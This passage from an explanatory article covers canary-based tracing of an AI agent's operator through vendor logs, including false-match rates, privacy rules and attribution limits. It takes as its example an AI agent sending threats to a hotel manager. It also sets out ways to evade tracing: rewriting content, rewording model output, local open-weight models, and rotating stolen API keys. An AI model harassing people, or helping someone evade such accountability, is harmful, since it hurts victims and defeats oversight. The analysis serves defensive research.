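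Two of these results are less certain than they look. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not check how much this helped the classifier. With only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, one more false match raises the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a vendor's real logs, in which customers' sessions would be far more varied.

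Operators can lower the recovery rate by rewriting incoming content. Rewriting aimed at the listed features reduced the rate sharply in conversation and moderately in the hacking exercises, but hardly at all on the web, where the menus, headings and text tend to repeat a page's purpose. Rewriting also often harmed the agent's own work. In separate tests with more signals, rewritten conversations lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, and hacking agents solved far fewer challenges.

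This loss of content protects the method only if the agent needs to understand what it reads. An agent that books hotels needs names and prices, but one that sends the manager the same threats whatever she replies could carry on without most of her message. If that agent's software never passes her replies to the model, a canary in them can't work at all.

### Why a match is weak evidence by itself

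Because the vendor checks every session in the window, even a false-match rate of 1.5% can flag many innocent sessions. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active and one belongs to the agent threatening the manager. At the conversation setting, the search will probably find that session, but it will also flag about 1,500 innocent ones. A flagged session picked at random would have about a 1 in 1,550 chance of being the right one. At the web setting, the search would flag about 10,600 innocent sessions.

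Chocron and colleagues also tested a stricter rule for conversations, which requires the vendor to find six of nine signals. This reduces false matches to 0.2%, or about 200 innocent sessions, but finds the right session only 79% of the time. Ranking the matches helps the vendor decide where to look first. A narrower window would also reduce the number of false matches. If only 10,000 sessions were active, the stricter rule would flag about 20 innocent ones.

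The marketplace could instead run a second test, with new signals in another message, and ask the vendor to count only sessions that match both times. If errors in the two tests were independent, the numbers would fall quickly:

| Tests that a session must match | 1.5% rule: innocent sessions flagged | 1.5% rule: chance of finding the right one | 0.2% rule: innocent sessions flagged | 0.2% rule: chance of finding the right one |
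|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,500 | 96.4% | 200 | 79.0% |
| Two | 22.5 | 92.9% | 0.4 | 62.4% |
| Three | 0.3 | 89.6% | Almost none | 49.3% |

On these figures, repeating the looser test is better than using the strict one. Two loose tests flag fewer wrong sessions than one strict test and are more likely to find the right session. Three loose tests flag about as few wrong sessions as two strict tests, and find the right session 90% of the time instead of 62%.

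But the errors may well be correlated. An agent that handles complaints for an airline reads anxious, repetitive messages all day, so it might match every time. If 10% of the 1,500 innocent sessions always matched, a second test would leave about 170 of them instead of 23, and a third would still leave about 150. The two sets of signals may also overlap. Two random draws of five from the same 30 signals share at least one 63% of the time, though the investigator can avoid this by drawing the second set from the remaining 25.

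Large customers are also likely to match repeatedly by chance, whatever their agents are doing. If the agent starts a new session for each message, no single session can match twice, so the vendor has to look for accounts that do. At a 1.5% false-match rate, a company with 100 active sessions has a 78% chance that at least one of them matches in any given test.

A better second test is to check whether a flagged session produced the threats that the manager received. The vendor can do this because it logs what its models write as well as what they read. If the agent's software sent the model's words unchanged, this check could clear nearly all of the 1,500 innocent sessions. The vendor might also find the session without a canary, by searching its logs for the threats. An operator can prevent a match by rewording the model's output, but many won't bother.

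### When there is no vendor, or the wrong account

The canary protocol assumes that a vendor runs the model, keeps logs and answers honestly. An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine avoids the protocol because no vendor is involved. Many people instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, and that company may keep logs. Someone who rents a server to run the model also leaves a customer record, but the server's owner would not normally have a searchable log of what the model read.

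Attackers already use both downloadable models and other people's accounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

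If an API key has been stolen, tracing a request by its key leads to the key's owner rather than the thief. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. His software switched between keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Members of a criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks. In cases like these, a canary could identify the right session, but the account holder would not be the person responsible. The vendor would have to separate the thief's requests from the owner's, perhaps by network address or by what the requests were for.

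When access is resold, the account belongs to the reseller, and many unrelated customers may share it. Anthropic says that resellers often save their customers' exchanges, so the reseller may hold the only record identifying the operator. But a reseller that relies on fake accounts and stolen cards is unlikely to answer an abuse team's questions.

Even established companies may pass requests on to another company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had silently sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If one of those customers had been running the threatening agent, a fingerprint might have correctly identified Claude and a canary might have appeared in Anthropic's logs, but under an account the customer did not know about. Only Moonshot could have linked the request to its customer.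 Fingerprints can help detect such substitutions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes identifying an unknown model from checking whether a service still behaves like the model it claims to provide.

Some vendors will not help. They may delete logs within days or promise business customers not to keep any, and a vendor in another country may ignore the request. Chocron and colleagues exclude dishonest vendors from their analysis. Even if the search finds nothing, the agent may have used one of the vendors that replied, because the canary may never have reached the model or the log may no longer exist.

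### Who should be allowed to ask

A tool that finds the operator of an abusive agent could also help a government find a dissident who runs an agent, or a company find a critic who does. There is demand for such uses, since the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

Chocron and colleagues would therefore not let victims search for themselves. The hotel manager would report the threats to an authorised body, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The vendor would check who was asking and whether they had a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. It would also keep each request secret from the operator, who might otherwise change accounts.

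These are sensible rules, but letting a platform's abuse team ask for a search should not entitle it to a customer's name. In the manager's case, the vendor can stop the threats without telling anyone who sent them. Chocron and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the consequences of a mistake, and a vendor could do so like this:

| What the vendor does | Evidence it should have first |
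|---|---|
| Has a trained employee look at the flagged session | A high-ranking match in a narrow window |
| Warns the operator or pauses the agent | The threats themselves, or other clear signs of the harm, in the session's output |
| Closes the account | The same, plus a check for stolen keys and resold access |
| Gives the operator's name to the requester | All of the above, plus a court order or equivalent legal process |

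Even the first step intrudes on a customer's privacy, because an employee reads their conversation. Doing this for 1,500 false matches would be unacceptable, so the vendor should first narrow the list with software, for example by searching the flagged sessions for the text of the threats. Once an investigation is over, the vendor should normally tell the people whose accounts it acted against, so that anyone wrongly accused can appeal.

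### What the account holder may still dispute

Even if every check points to the small travel company's account, that does not show whether the threats were organic, manipulated or adversarial.

The vendor's log is a good place to look for the difference, because it contains the standing instructions and the messages the model received. But the operator's software supplied that text, and it can be misleading, as the espionage group's false story about security testing was. The log also may not show who typed an instruction or whether a manager at the company had approved it.

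The company might legally owe the hotel compensation even if it never intended the threats, for example because it ignored earlier complaints. A criminal charge would usually require proof of what a particular person knew or intended, and the name on the account may not be that person's.
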